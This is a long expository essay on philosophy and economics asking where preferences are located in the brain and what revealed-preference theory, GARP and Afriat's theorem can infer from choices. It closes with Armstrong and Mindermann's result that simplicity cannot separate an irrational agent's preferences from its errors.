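# Where human preferences are located in the brain, and what choices reveal about them

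## What it means to locate a preference

A preference is a comparative evaluation that ranks one option, or one state of the world, above another. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people choose, and many moral philosophers hold that people's lives go better the more of their preferences are satisfied. Both groups assume that people have preferences and that an observer can find out what they are. In ordinary life, finding out seems easy. A woman leaves home to catch a train, takes a wrong turn, and reaches the platform a minute after it has left. Anyone who hears the story will say that she wanted to catch the train and failed.

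What makes that true is less obvious. She walked away from the station, so her route alone does not show it; someone out for a stroll might have taken the same streets. But she had a ticket in her pocket, she swore when she saw the empty platform, and if a friend had stopped her at the corner, she would have said where she was going. Presumably something in her brain also differed from what happens in the brain of someone out for a stroll. All of this is evidence that she wanted the train, but it does not settle which of these things, if any, is the preference itself and which are only signs of it.

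### Fulfilment as a match with the world

The question matters morally because some theories of welfare tie what is good for a person to what that person desires. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) distinguishes three kinds of theory about what is good for a person. Hedonistic theories hold that the best life is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theories hold that it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. Preference utilitarianism combines the desire-fulfilment account with the claim that the right action is the one that produces the most fulfilment overall.

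Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* gives the standard definition of fulfilment in this sense, which is that the world satisfies someone's preference that *p* exactly when *p* is true. The person need not know that *p* is true or feel anything. The woman's preference for being on the train therefore went unfulfilled when the train left without her, a minute before she reached the platform and found out.

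Brian Tomasik tests intuitions about this with two cases in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006). A dying grandfather tells one listener that he wants his fortune to go to his favourite grandson, and the listener keeps quiet about it. A guest reads a diary marked private while its owner is in the shower. Neither the grandfather nor the diary's owner will ever suffer as a result, yet each had a preference about the world that went unmet. Tomasik finds the grandfather's case hard and leans towards saying that such preferences count.

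Parfit thought that a theory which counts every preference goes too far. Suppose a man meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wants him to recover. The stranger recovers, but the two never meet again and the man never hears of it. Parfit found it implausible that the recovery makes the man's own life go better, so he turned to a narrower theory that counts only preferences about one's own life. On that theory, being deceived still counts, even if the victim never finds out. *Hidden Desires* (2022), a defence of the desire theory, still has to address the objection about the stranger. But this dispute is about which fulfilled preferences are good for the person who has them, and nobody in it denies that the man's preference was fulfilled without his knowledge.

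Another of Parfit's examples matters more for anyone who hopes to find preferences in the brain. He imagines injecting someone with a drag that leaves her, every morning, with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The doses are free and plentiful, and neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If welfare is the sum of fulfilled desires weighted by strength, the injection has greatly increased her welfare. Parfit rejects that result and proposes to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a whole stretch of it. The woman's global preference is not to be an addict. A brain scan in the morning would presumably pick up her craving first, which Parfit's account doesn't count.

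Many defenders of the theory count what a person would prefer after careful deliberation with full information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) points out that there seems to be no easy way to work out what those preferences would be. Such a preference may also have no location in her brain today, although facts about her brain now may help determine what it would be.

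### Two problems and two claims

The essayist niplav (2023) raises this difficulty as an objection to preference utilitarianism. If preferences are what matters, someone has to say where in the world they are. niplav splits this into two problems. The identification problem is to determine which physical systems have preferences. People surely do, mice probably do, and thermostats perhaps don't. The location problem is to find where the preferences are in a system that has them. For humans, that means distinguishing the computation in the brain that *is* the preference from those for perceiving the street, remembering the timetable or moving the legs.

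According to niplav, the location problem is unsolved even for humans, because identifying the computation that constitutes a person's preferences remains an issue; niplav refers to a 2021 paper by Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv, who doubt that the brain stores values. niplav also discusses revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose, and argues that an observer must assume some irrationality to tell which human preferences have gone unfulfilled. Otherwise she could always suppose that everyone is perfectly fulfilling their own preferences at every moment, and that the woman at the corner turned left because she wanted to.

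niplav spends about a sentence on each claim and proves neither. They also need different kinds of support. Whether anyone has pinned down the computation is a matter of fact about neuroscience, and new recordings could change the answer. The claim about revealed preference concerns what follows from what, so everything depends on exactly which assumptions the observer makes and what she is allowed to look at.

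The economist Amartya Sen raised a version of the second worry against his own profession in the 1970s, long before the essay. As *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical* (2016) restates it, if every choice reveals a preference for the chosen option over the alternatives, then a person who chooses "cannot do other than maximize her utility". Sen was criticizing the view of people as self-seeking, and niplav is criticizing a theory of what is morally good, but both problems arise from describing choice in a way that leaves no room for choosing badly.

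A thought experiment of Zinke's helps show why this should bother preference utilitarians in particular. If a preference is fulfilled when it matches the world, one can fulfil it by changing either the world or the preference. Zinke imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and installs strong preferences for whatever is already the case, and suspects that many preference utilitarians would balk at plugging everyone in. An observer who explains each choice as a success does something similar without changing the person. She writes down a preference for whatever the person did, and so finds nothing to put right.

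### Why behaviour alone is a poor test

niplav argues against solving the identification problem by defining a system's preferences as whatever its behaviour tends to bring about, regardless of its internal workings. By that definition, every physical system would have preferences, and any system in equilibrium, such as a stone at the bottom of a valley, would seem to have achieved them.

Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay lists cases that show the simple test applies too widely. By that test, a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees prefers the room at that temperature, and opening a window thwarts it. Gravity prefers balls on the ground, so throwing one upwards violates its wishes for a second or two, and a knee prefers to jerk under the hammer. Tomasik concludes that talk of preferences is really about agents, especially conscious ones, but he thinks the identification problem has answers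 that come in degrees. He argues that animals are in some respects very complicated thermostats, so he would give a simple thermostat an extremely small weight. He would rather thwart ten million of them than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds.

The computer scientist Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), criticises a more careful behavioural test. It tests for optimising rather than preferring, but the two tests fail in much the same way. Roughly, it says that a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system did not exist or acted randomly. A bottle cap meets this definition because it keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill, yet it is only a rigid object that somebody else designed for that purpose. The cap could be ruled out on the grounds that it is simpler to describe as a piece of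 rigid material than as an optimiser, so Filan adds a more complex example, his liver. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance is far higher than it would be without it, and the definition wrongly implies that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

Some real optimisers also fail the test, as Filan notes in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. These counterexamples come from philosophical puzzles about responsibility, in which a backup would secure the same outcome anyway. Suppose the woman has a friend who would drive her to the station if she started to wander. Her own efforts then make no difference to whether she catches the train, so she no longer passes the test even though she is still trying to catch it.

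Filan concludes that a good definition would refer to a system's internal workings, so that one could tell whether the system meets it by inspecting the mechanism. In a later review of the bottle-cap post, he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced such a definition.

Some philosophers think behaviour can be a better guide than this if it has to meet a stricter test. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a strategy he calls the intentional stance, in which one treats a thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them. He acknowledges that one can treat even a lectern as a fully rational agent that desires above all to stay where it is. The prediction that it will stay there will always be right, but it is worthless because everybody knew that already. The stance is useful with people because it allows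 predictions that no one could practicably work out from physics. For example, someone who overhears one side of a telephone call about dinner can predict that a car will arrive within the hour and that somebody in it will be carrying a bottle of wine.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, adds a condition that excludes the thermostat more cleanly. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those cases. What they have in common is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. The woman meets this condition easily, because she would have run, hailed a taxi, asked for directions or changed platforms, and "she wanted the train" explains all of these. The thermostat does not meet it, because one mechanism explains everything it does.

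Dennett's strategy is a reasonable way to decide who has preferences, but it helps much less in deciding what those preferences are. He says that it starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate. His basic rule for desires is to attribute the ones a system *ought* to have, such as survival, food and the absence of pain. The observer therefore relies on a good deal that she did not learn from watching. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about exactly which desires they have.

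### Three things that go by one name

Preferences are hard to locate partly because the word "preference" refers to at least three different things, and people easily switch between them in arguments.

A preference can mean a pattern of choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by what people choose and dropping mental states from economics. On this reading, someone prefers tea to coffee if she takes tea when both are on offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two reasons to doubt this definition. First, people seem to have preferences about things they can never choose between, such as winning a particular lottery prize. Second, a choice often depends on beliefs as much as on wants. For example, a woman may turn left because she thinks the station is on the left.

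"Preference" can also mean a mental ranking, a state of mind that helps cause a choice and can persist even when the person mistakenly chooses something else. This is the ordinary sense, in which the woman still preferred the train while she walked away from it. The welfare theories also depend on this sense, because a ranking has content that the world can match or fail to match.

A preference can also mean a quantity in the brain. Neuroscientists who study choice look for activity that rises and falls with subjective value, or how much an option is worth to a person, which they estimate from her choices. This quantity might be what a mental ranking consists of, only one part of it, or no part of it. Some psychologists hold that people often construct their rankings only when someone asks for them, and that the way the question is put affects the ranking. If so, a search for a stored ranking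 beforehand would find nothing, even though the person answers sincerely and acts on her answer.

Sen complained in "Rational Fools" (1977), in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done and describe her actual choices. A person with no use for these distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". niplav's two claims show why it matters to distinguish the senses of "preference". The claim about the brain concerns a mechanism, and the claim about revealed preference concerns a pattern of choice. Preference utilitarians care about both only as guides to the ranking.

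### Order and size

Economists usually represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Suppose the woman ranks the train above the bus and the bus above staying at home. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because in ordinal utility only the order matters. This requires that she can compare any two options and that her preferences never form a cycle.

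Cardinal utility also represents how far apart the options are, and it is usually measured with gambles. We can set the train at 1 and staying at home at 0, and offer her a choice between the bus for certain and a gamble that gives her the train with probability *p* and otherwise leaves her at home. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.8, the bus is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Another woman with the same ranking might be indifferent at 0.3, and for her the bus is closer in value to staying at home than to the train. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and the numbers do not measure pleasure.

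Simple choices among the train, the bus and home would never distinguish these two women, because such choices show only how each woman ranks the options. A firing rate in the brain has a size as well as an order. To test whether it tracks how much the options are worth, a neuroscientist needs to compare it with choices that involve risk or varying amounts.

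## What consistent choices show about preferences

When neuroscientists compare brain activity with choices, they rely on revealed preference, an idea economists had already developed. The observer records what someone chose and what else she could have chosen, and infers that she ranks her choice at least as high as the alternatives. Enough of these comparisons form a ranking, though it usually leaves some options unranked relative to each other.

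To infer a person's ranking of options from a record of her choices, an observer must assume that she took the option she ranked highest among those available, that her ranking stayed the same from one choice to the next, and that the observer's list of available options matches what she thought was available. The record alone cannot confirm any of these assumptions, but it can show that they can't all be true. Much of the theory is about when a record shows this.

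### From Samuelson to Afriat

By the 1930s economists had largely stopped trying to measure pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto had argued that nobody could measure it accurately and that social scientists should use rankings instead. Samuelson's 1938 paper went further and started from purchases. Its only restriction was the weak axiom, which says that someone who picks one batch of goods over another does not also pick the second over the first. Samuelson showed that this was enough to recover the standard theory of consumer demand. The philosopher Francesco Guala points out in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* that the phrase "revealed preference" came only in 1948. Scholars still disagree about whether Samuelson meant to do away with mental states. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed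 preference as a broad programme containing several sharply different theories.

The weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, so it can miss a longer loop in which someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which forbids loops of any length. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, note that Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed the observer knew what the consumer would buy at every possible set of prices. Nobody has such a record, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat started instead from a finite list of purchases and worked out when some utility function fits it. His condition is now called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), the name Hal Varian gave it in 1982.

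If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, she ranks A at least as high as B. If B would have left her with money to spare, she ranks A strictly higher, because she could have had B and a little more. Her purchases satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if these rankings never form a cycle that includes a strict ranking.

That strict step depends on the assumption that more is better, or at least that there is always some slightly different bundle she would like more. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain that the theory needs this assumption because a person who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything, so total indifference fits every possible record of purchases.

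### Two weeks of coffee and cake

A shopper spends £20 a week on coffee and cake. In week one a coffee costs £1 and a cake £2. In week two the prices are swapped, and she buys 9 coffees and 2 cakes. Whether she passes the test depends on what she bought in week one.

| Bundle | Cost in week one | Cost in week two |
|---|---|---|
| 9 coffees, 2 cakes | £13 | £20 |
| 8 coffees, 6 cakes | £20 | £22 |
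| 4 coffees, 8 cakes | £20 | £16 |

If she bought 8 coffees and 6 cakes in week one, her choices pass the consistency test. She could have bought 9 coffees and 2 cakes for £13 that week, so she ranks the bundle she chose above that one. In week two, 8 coffees and 6 cakes would have cost £22, more than she had, so buying something else is consistent with that ranking.

If she bought 4 coffees and 8 cakes in week one, she fails GARP. She again turned down 9 coffees and 2 cakes, which would have cost £13. But in week two she spent £20 on 9 coffees and 2 cakes when she could have had 4 coffees and 8 cakes for £16. Her choices imply that she strictly prefers each bundle to the other, which no ranking allows. GARP does not show which week's choice was a mistake, or whether either was, since she may have come to like cake less by week two.

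Afriat's theorem is that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function fits it, leaving aside functions that allow total indifference. One direction is easy. If a function fits and the purchases still run in a circle with a strict step, then the utility of the first bundle must be greater than itself, which is absurd. The other direction is the surprising one, and the proof shows how to build the function. The observer looks for a number *u* for each week, standing for the utility of what the shopper bought, and a positive number *λ*, standing for what an extra pound was worth to her that week. For any two weeks *s* and *t*, the numbers have to satisfy

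*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ × (cost of week *s*'s bundle at week *t*'s prices − cost of week *t*'s bundle at week *t*'s prices).

For the purchases that pass, this gives *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 7*λ*₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ + 2*λ*₂. Setting *u*₁ = 7, *u*₂ = 0, *λ*₁ = 1 and *λ*₂ = 4 satisfies both. The utility of *c* coffees and *k* cakes is the smaller of *c* + 2*k* − 13 and 8*c* + 4*k* − 80. This formula gives 8 coffees and 6 cakes a score of 7, and 9 coffees and 2 cakes a score of 0. In each week, nothing she could have afforded scored higher than what she bought. For the purchases that fail, the conditions are *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 7*λ*₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 4*λ*₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −7*λ*₁ − 4*λ*₂, which is impossible when both *λ*s are positive.

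There is little reason to expect to find 8*c* + 4*k* − 80 in the shopper's brain, since it is one of infinitely many formulas that fit her purchases. Setting *λ*₂ at 10 would have produced another. Afriat's function is also always concave, meaning roughly that each extra helping adds no more than the one before. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that with ordinary prices no set of purchases can test for concavity, because a concave function fits whenever any reasonable function does. A shopper whose real tastes are not concave can therefore pass the consistency test, and the observer will still write down a concave function for her.

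### How consistent people are

GARP is an all-or-nothing test, and one careless purchase is enough to fail it. In 1972 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly someone fails, the critical cost efficiency index. All the budgets are shrunk by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear, and the index is the fraction that remains. The inconsistent shopper had £20 each week. She turned down a £13 bundle in the first week and a £16 bundle, the one she had chosen the week before, in the second. Once the budgets fall below £16, she can no longer afford that bundle in the second week, so the contradiction disappears. Her index is 16/20, or 0.8. A score of 1 means the budgets did not need to be shrunk.

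Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave such a test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions online, each time clicking on a point on a line that showed the possible ways of dividing points between two accounts. If the line ran from 100 points in one account to 50 in the other, the participant gave up two points in the first account for each point in the second. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 decisions at random, then one of the two accounts with equal probability, and paid 25 euro cents for each point in it. The slope of the line varied between decisions, which matters because someone who spends her whole budget can contradict herself on two lines only if they cross.

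The average score was 0.881, so the budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent to remove a typical participant's contradictions. An earlier group of 93 students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 budget lines and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch participants, low earners scored 3.3 percentage points below high earners, older people 5.1 points below younger ones, less educated people 2.6 points below more educated ones, and women 2.4 points below men. Neuroscientists have also given similar tests to people with brain damage.

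Choi and colleagues compared the score with household wealth to see whether it was related to life outside the experiment. Households had 15 to 19 percent more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education and family structure. Adding income from earlier years hardly changed the result. This suggests that the test measures more than how well people use a computer mouse, but a correlation cannot show that inconsistency costs people money. The estimate is also imprecise, and the main comparison covers only 517 households.

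A person can score high and still choose badly. A participant who put every point in the same account each time would score 1, because her choices would be perfectly consistent with caring only about that account. Yet on a line running from 50 points in her account to 100 in the other, she would give up an even chance of 100 points for an even chance of 50. Choi and colleagues found 29 people who did almost exactly this. To catch such choices, they added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and scored both sets together. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

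The mirror image only makes sense if people don't care which account their money comes from. That is surely true, but the observer assumed it rather than inferring it from their choices. GARP places no limit on what someone may want, so a consistent preference for one account satisfies it as well as any other.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Even when someone scores 1, much of her ranking remains unknown. Suppose the shopper had bought 8 coffees and 6 cakes in week one and 6 coffees and 8 cakes in week two. Each bundle would have cost £22 in the week she bought the other, so she never had a choice between them. Her choices would pass the test, but an observer could not tell which bundle she prefers. According to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), in such cases some rankings that fit the record put the first bundle higher and others put the second higher. The observer knows even less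 about her preferences for goods she was never offered, such as tea, because the record covers only coffee and cake.

The record doesn't show how strongly she prefers anything either. Choices between gambles can show this, but only if we assume that people maximise expected utility, meaning that they weight the utility of each outcome by its probability and choose the gamble with the highest total. Echenique, Imai and Saito tested this assumption in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2018), using data from three experiments with more than 1,000 people each, including the Dutch one. Some people with high consistency scores came close to maximising expected utility, and others were far from it. Preference strengths inferred from gambles would be unreliable for the second group, even though their choices form a good ranking.

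Choi and colleagues point out that people may also choose consistently because they have adopted a simple rule for a complicated problem. Someone who divided the points equally every time would pass the test perfectly. The ranking the observer infers would then describe the rule, and the person's own preferences might be different.

A more serious problem is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In Guala's example, Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but thinks Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, thinks both are open, and goes there too. The two men make the same choice but have opposite preferences. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Alex Rosenberg have both pressed this argument against defining preferences by choices. An observer who knew Tony's beliefs could work out his preference, or the reverse,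 but she can't work out either from his choice alone. She could sensibly add his beliefs to her description of the situation, but that would bring back the kind of mental state that the strict version of the theory was meant to remove.

More choices sometimes help. If Tony goes to Vesuvio the next evening, the observer may guess what happened. But no number of bets can solve some versions of the problem. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £10 if it stays dry. The obvious explanation is that she thinks rain has a probability of one half, but she would also be indifferent if she thought the probability was one third and a pound was worth twice as much to her on a wet day, perhaps because she would need a taxi (1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1). Both explanations predict the same choices for every bet on the weather, because her choices depend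 only on the probability of each kind of weather multiplied by what money is worth to her in it.

Economists call this state-dependent utility. Echenique and colleagues prove a related result for their own measure. If a set of choices fits expected utility with the odds distorted by up to a given factor, it also fits with the correct odds and the value of money in each state distorted by up to the same factor, and vice versa. Experimenters can reduce the problem by telling people the probabilities, as Choi and colleagues did, and by using states that nobody has reason to care about for their own sake, such as which of two accounts a computer picks. Outside the laboratory, people bet on their health, their jobs and the weather, which they usually do care about.

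### Whether the ranking is more than the choices

Milton Friedman thought economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. His best-known example is an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he had calculated the angles. On this view, an economist who writes 8*c* + 4*k* − 80 means only that the shopper buys coffee and cake as if she were maximising it.

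Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took a stricter view in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it: economists should test their theories only against choices, two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and a theory of choice should ideally describe people as maximising something. Gul and Pesendorfer were partly defending a division of labour, since they saw no reason for economists to take on the problems of psychology or neuroscience. That is reasonable enough if the aim is to predict, for example, how much coffee people will buy when the price goes up.

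The claim that two theories are the same if they imply the same choices is much harder to accept. Two women could make the same bets on the weather, one because she thinks rain has a probability of one half and the other because she would need a taxi if it rained. By Gul and Pesendorfer's standard, an economist has nothing to distinguish here. But if asked how likely rain is, the women would presumably give different answers.

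Dietrich and List see no reason to disregard those answers. They argue that no science fixes in advance what will count as evidence, and that a theory can be about much more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived. In the same way, choices can be evidence of a ranking without being the ranking. If the best theory of what people do includes beliefs and preferences, economists should accept that these exist, just as physicists accept electrons. Sen's complaint that economists use one ordering for too many purposes fits this view, and Hausman goes further. Dietrich and List report that he regards beliefs and desires as part of ordinary reality, like tables and chairs, and thinks comparing them to electrons makes them sound more mysterious than they are.

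Johanna Thoma's "In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory" (2021) replies to Hausman's argument. She concedes that an economist has to consider how the chooser sees her options, which requires some facts about the mind. But she argues that once the options are described properly, a preference can still be a pattern of choice among them. On this view, Tony revealed a preference for pizza at Bella Napoli over a walk to a locked door. This answers the argument about belief well, and it may be all that economists need. A preference utilitarian needs more, because she wants to be able to say that Tony would rather have been at Vesuvio.

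Guala rejects both readings. He thinks a preference is a disposition, like the solubility of salt: whatever has the preference tends to act in certain ways, given certain beliefs and circumstances. Because this description includes beliefs, preferences are not just behaviour. But the disposition can have different causes, and it need not come from a mind. Economists and biologists apply the theory of choice to households, committees and even hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one when given electric shocks.

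One of Guala's examples is a hiring committee of three. One member ranks the candidates Smith, Jones, Brown; another, Brown, Smith, Jones; and the third, Jones, Brown, Smith. In pairwise votes, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's choices form a cycle although each member's ranking is consistent. A psychologist could examine all three members and not find the cycle, because it comes from the voting rule. Guala's slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

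Dietrich and List would object that a state of mind is whatever plays the right part in producing behaviour, so Guala's dispositions already count as states of mind. For humans, at least, the disagreement is then mostly about words. Guala accepts that human preferences usually rest on psychological mechanisms. Dietrich and List, for their part, agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not try to replace the psychology of choice with a description of brain processes.

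Guala's point about variety still matters to anyone looking for preferences in the brain, because it applies within a single person. Tony once fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offers him one, he feels nauseous and refuses. The second time, he feels nothing but remembers being ill and decides against it. By the third time, he refuses out of habit. Guala counts all three refusals as the same preference, but brain scans might well show a different mechanism each time.

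## Why assuming perfect rationality hides unfulfilled preferences

An observer who sees Tony turn down a pepperoni pizza will conclude that he preferred to go without it, and therefore that he got what he wanted. niplav thinks that inferences from revealed preference have to end this way unless the observer assumes some irrationality. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The observer's only evidence about what a person prefers is what the person does.
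2. The observer assumes perfect rationality, so the person always takes the available option that best serves her preferences.
3. A preference can be about anything, including doing exactly this, here and now.
4. So whatever the person does, there is a set of preferences that she fulfils completely by doing it.
5. Those preferences fit the evidence perfectly, so the observer can never rule them out.
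6. Therefore the observer can never show that any of the person's preferences went unfulfilled.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Most people will want to reject step 2, because people do not always choose what is best for them. But rejecting it helps the observer only if she replaces it with something else. Step 3, which niplav leaves unstated, matters more than it seems to.

### Four readings of one wrong turn

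The woman who missed her train could have turned left at a corner to reach the station, but she turned right to the park. Any explanation of her choice has to include a reward function and a planner. The reward function is a set of numbers for how much she wants each thing she could do. The planner is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her biases and errors. Her regret is the reward she could have had minus the reward she got.

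| Reading | Reward for left | Reward for right | How she chooses | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the train and errs | 1 | 0 | Usually well, but badly at this corner | 1 |
| She wants to go right and is perfectly rational | 0 | 1 | Always takes the highest reward | 0 |
| She wants nothing and acts by rote | 0 | 0 | Goes right whatever the rewards are | 0 |
| She wants to avoid the park and always does the worst thing for herself | 0 | −1 | Always takes the lowest reward | 1 |

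All four readings predict that she turns right, but they differ on whether anything went wrong and what a friend at the corner should have done for her.

Watching the woman for longer doesn't rule out the odd explanations, because they can be extended to fit each new observation. Suppose the council puts up a sign to the station, and the next morning she turns left. She now seems to have wanted the train all along and lost her way. But a perfectly rational woman might like going right at corners without signs and left at corners with them, and a woman who acts by rote might have a slightly longer routine than the observer thought. The ticket in her pocket and the swearing on the platform don't settle it either, because a woman with sufficiently odd tastes might enjoy carrying tickets and swearing at empty platforms.

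### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people make systematic errors. In their model, a person is always in one of several states and picks from a finite list of actions. Her policy, π, gives her action in every state. A reward function *R* gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner *p* takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

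Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as they can by assuming that she already knows the woman's whole policy, including what the woman would do in situations that will never arise, and how the world responds to each action. The observer would therefore learn nothing from watching further. A state can include everything that has happened so far, so the model also covers people whose behavior changes with the day of the week or how well they slept.

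Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. For example, the woman's turning right at the corner is compatible with a lifelong wish to avoid trains, if her planner would have sent her right whatever she wanted. The theorem's second half is that for any planner that can produce a given policy, some reward function makes it do so. The observer can therefore start with any reward function, or any planner that can produce the woman's policy, and find a match for it.

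This happens because a planner is a rule that maps every reward function the woman might have had to behavior, and she has only one. The observer sees only the behavior the rule produces for that reward function, and doesn't know which reward function it is.

With these definitions, niplav's claim about mistakes is easy to prove. Armstrong and Mindermann define regret as

Reg(π, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*^π(*R*),

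where *V*^π(*R*) is the total reward that the woman can expect from her actual policy and *V*\*(*R*) is the total she could expect from the best one. A perfectly rational planner is one that returns the best policy, so the two terms are equal and regret is zero for every reward function that fits. An observer who assumes perfect rationality will never find a mistake, because she has defined mistakes out of existence.

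The theorem shows that if the observer drops that assumption and puts nothing in its place, every reward function fits the woman's behaviour, so the observer can't identify her mistakes or say anything about what she wants. niplav wrote that the observer must assume "a certain level of irrationality", but a level is not enough. An observer who assumed that the woman always does the worst thing for herself, which is about as irrational as anyone could be, would conclude that she hates the park. The observer has to assume which errors the woman makes and when. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what people want, or about what counts as choosing well, that can't be learned from any amount of observed behaviour.

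They compare their result to Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little loose, because what the woman wants is a fact about her. But the observer also uses her wants as the standard for judging whether she chose well, and cannot derive that standard from her behaviour.

Not knowing what someone wants makes it much harder to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes the resulting regret at least half the largest possible. At a single corner, some reward function makes the regret as large as possible whichever way a friend sends the woman. If he sends her left and she values right at 1 and left at −1, she loses 2. If he sends her right, the opposite reward function gives the same loss.

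### Why simpler explanations do not settle it

Scientists constantly face this kind of problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists generally prefer the simple ones. The idea that the woman always does the worst thing for herself looks contrived, so we might expect a preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. They then consider three pairs of planners and reward functions that they call degenerate, which generalize the strange readings of the wrong turn. The first pair combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the woman's policy does in each state and 0 to everything else. The second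 combines a planner that ignores rewards and always returns her policy with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The third reverses the signs in the first, so the planner takes the action with the lowest reward and her own actions score −1. Her regret is zero under the first two pairs, but under the third she loses 1 at every step.

All three are very simple relative to the alternatives. Suppose the shortest program for any compatible pair is a million characters long. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives the woman's policy, and building any of the degenerate pairs from the policy takes only a few more lines, perhaps 200 characters. Each degenerate pair therefore has a program of at most 1,000,200 characters, so it is among the simplest explanations of her behaviour, even if another pair is simpler.

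The same reasoning applies to the sensible explanation, whatever that is. We can put a minus sign in front of its reward function and change its planner to reverse the sign of any reward function before using it. The two changes cancel out, so the policy is the same, but under the new explanation, the woman wants the opposite of everything she wanted under the original. The new program is only slightly longer, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's preferences from their exact reverse.

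Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the degenerate ones. A sensible account would have to state how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference and thousands like it. It would also have to include how judgements about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and sometimes in the same person after somebody argues with them. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from errors without finding one.

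This part of the argument is weaker than the proofs. An account can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour, particularly if her brain contains something like wants and a method for pursuing them. The reasoning also seems to undermine Occam's razor in general. By the same argument, a single law listing everything that ever happens would be only slightly more complex than the best theory of physics, yet nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics.

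A physicist who only wants predictions can use either theory, because they predict the same events. But someone who wants to help the woman can't be indifferent between explanations that predict exactly the same behaviour, because they differ on whether to turn her round at the corner. A strict rule of always choosing the shortest program might favour the ordinary reading over its reverse, but only by a handful of characters, which would be a strange reason to think that she wanted to catch her train.

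Program length also depends on the programming language, so the critic could invent one in which the sensible account of a human being is the single character 0 and every other account takes millions of characters. Complexity theory allows this because, although switching languages changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed amount, that amount can be arbitrarily large.

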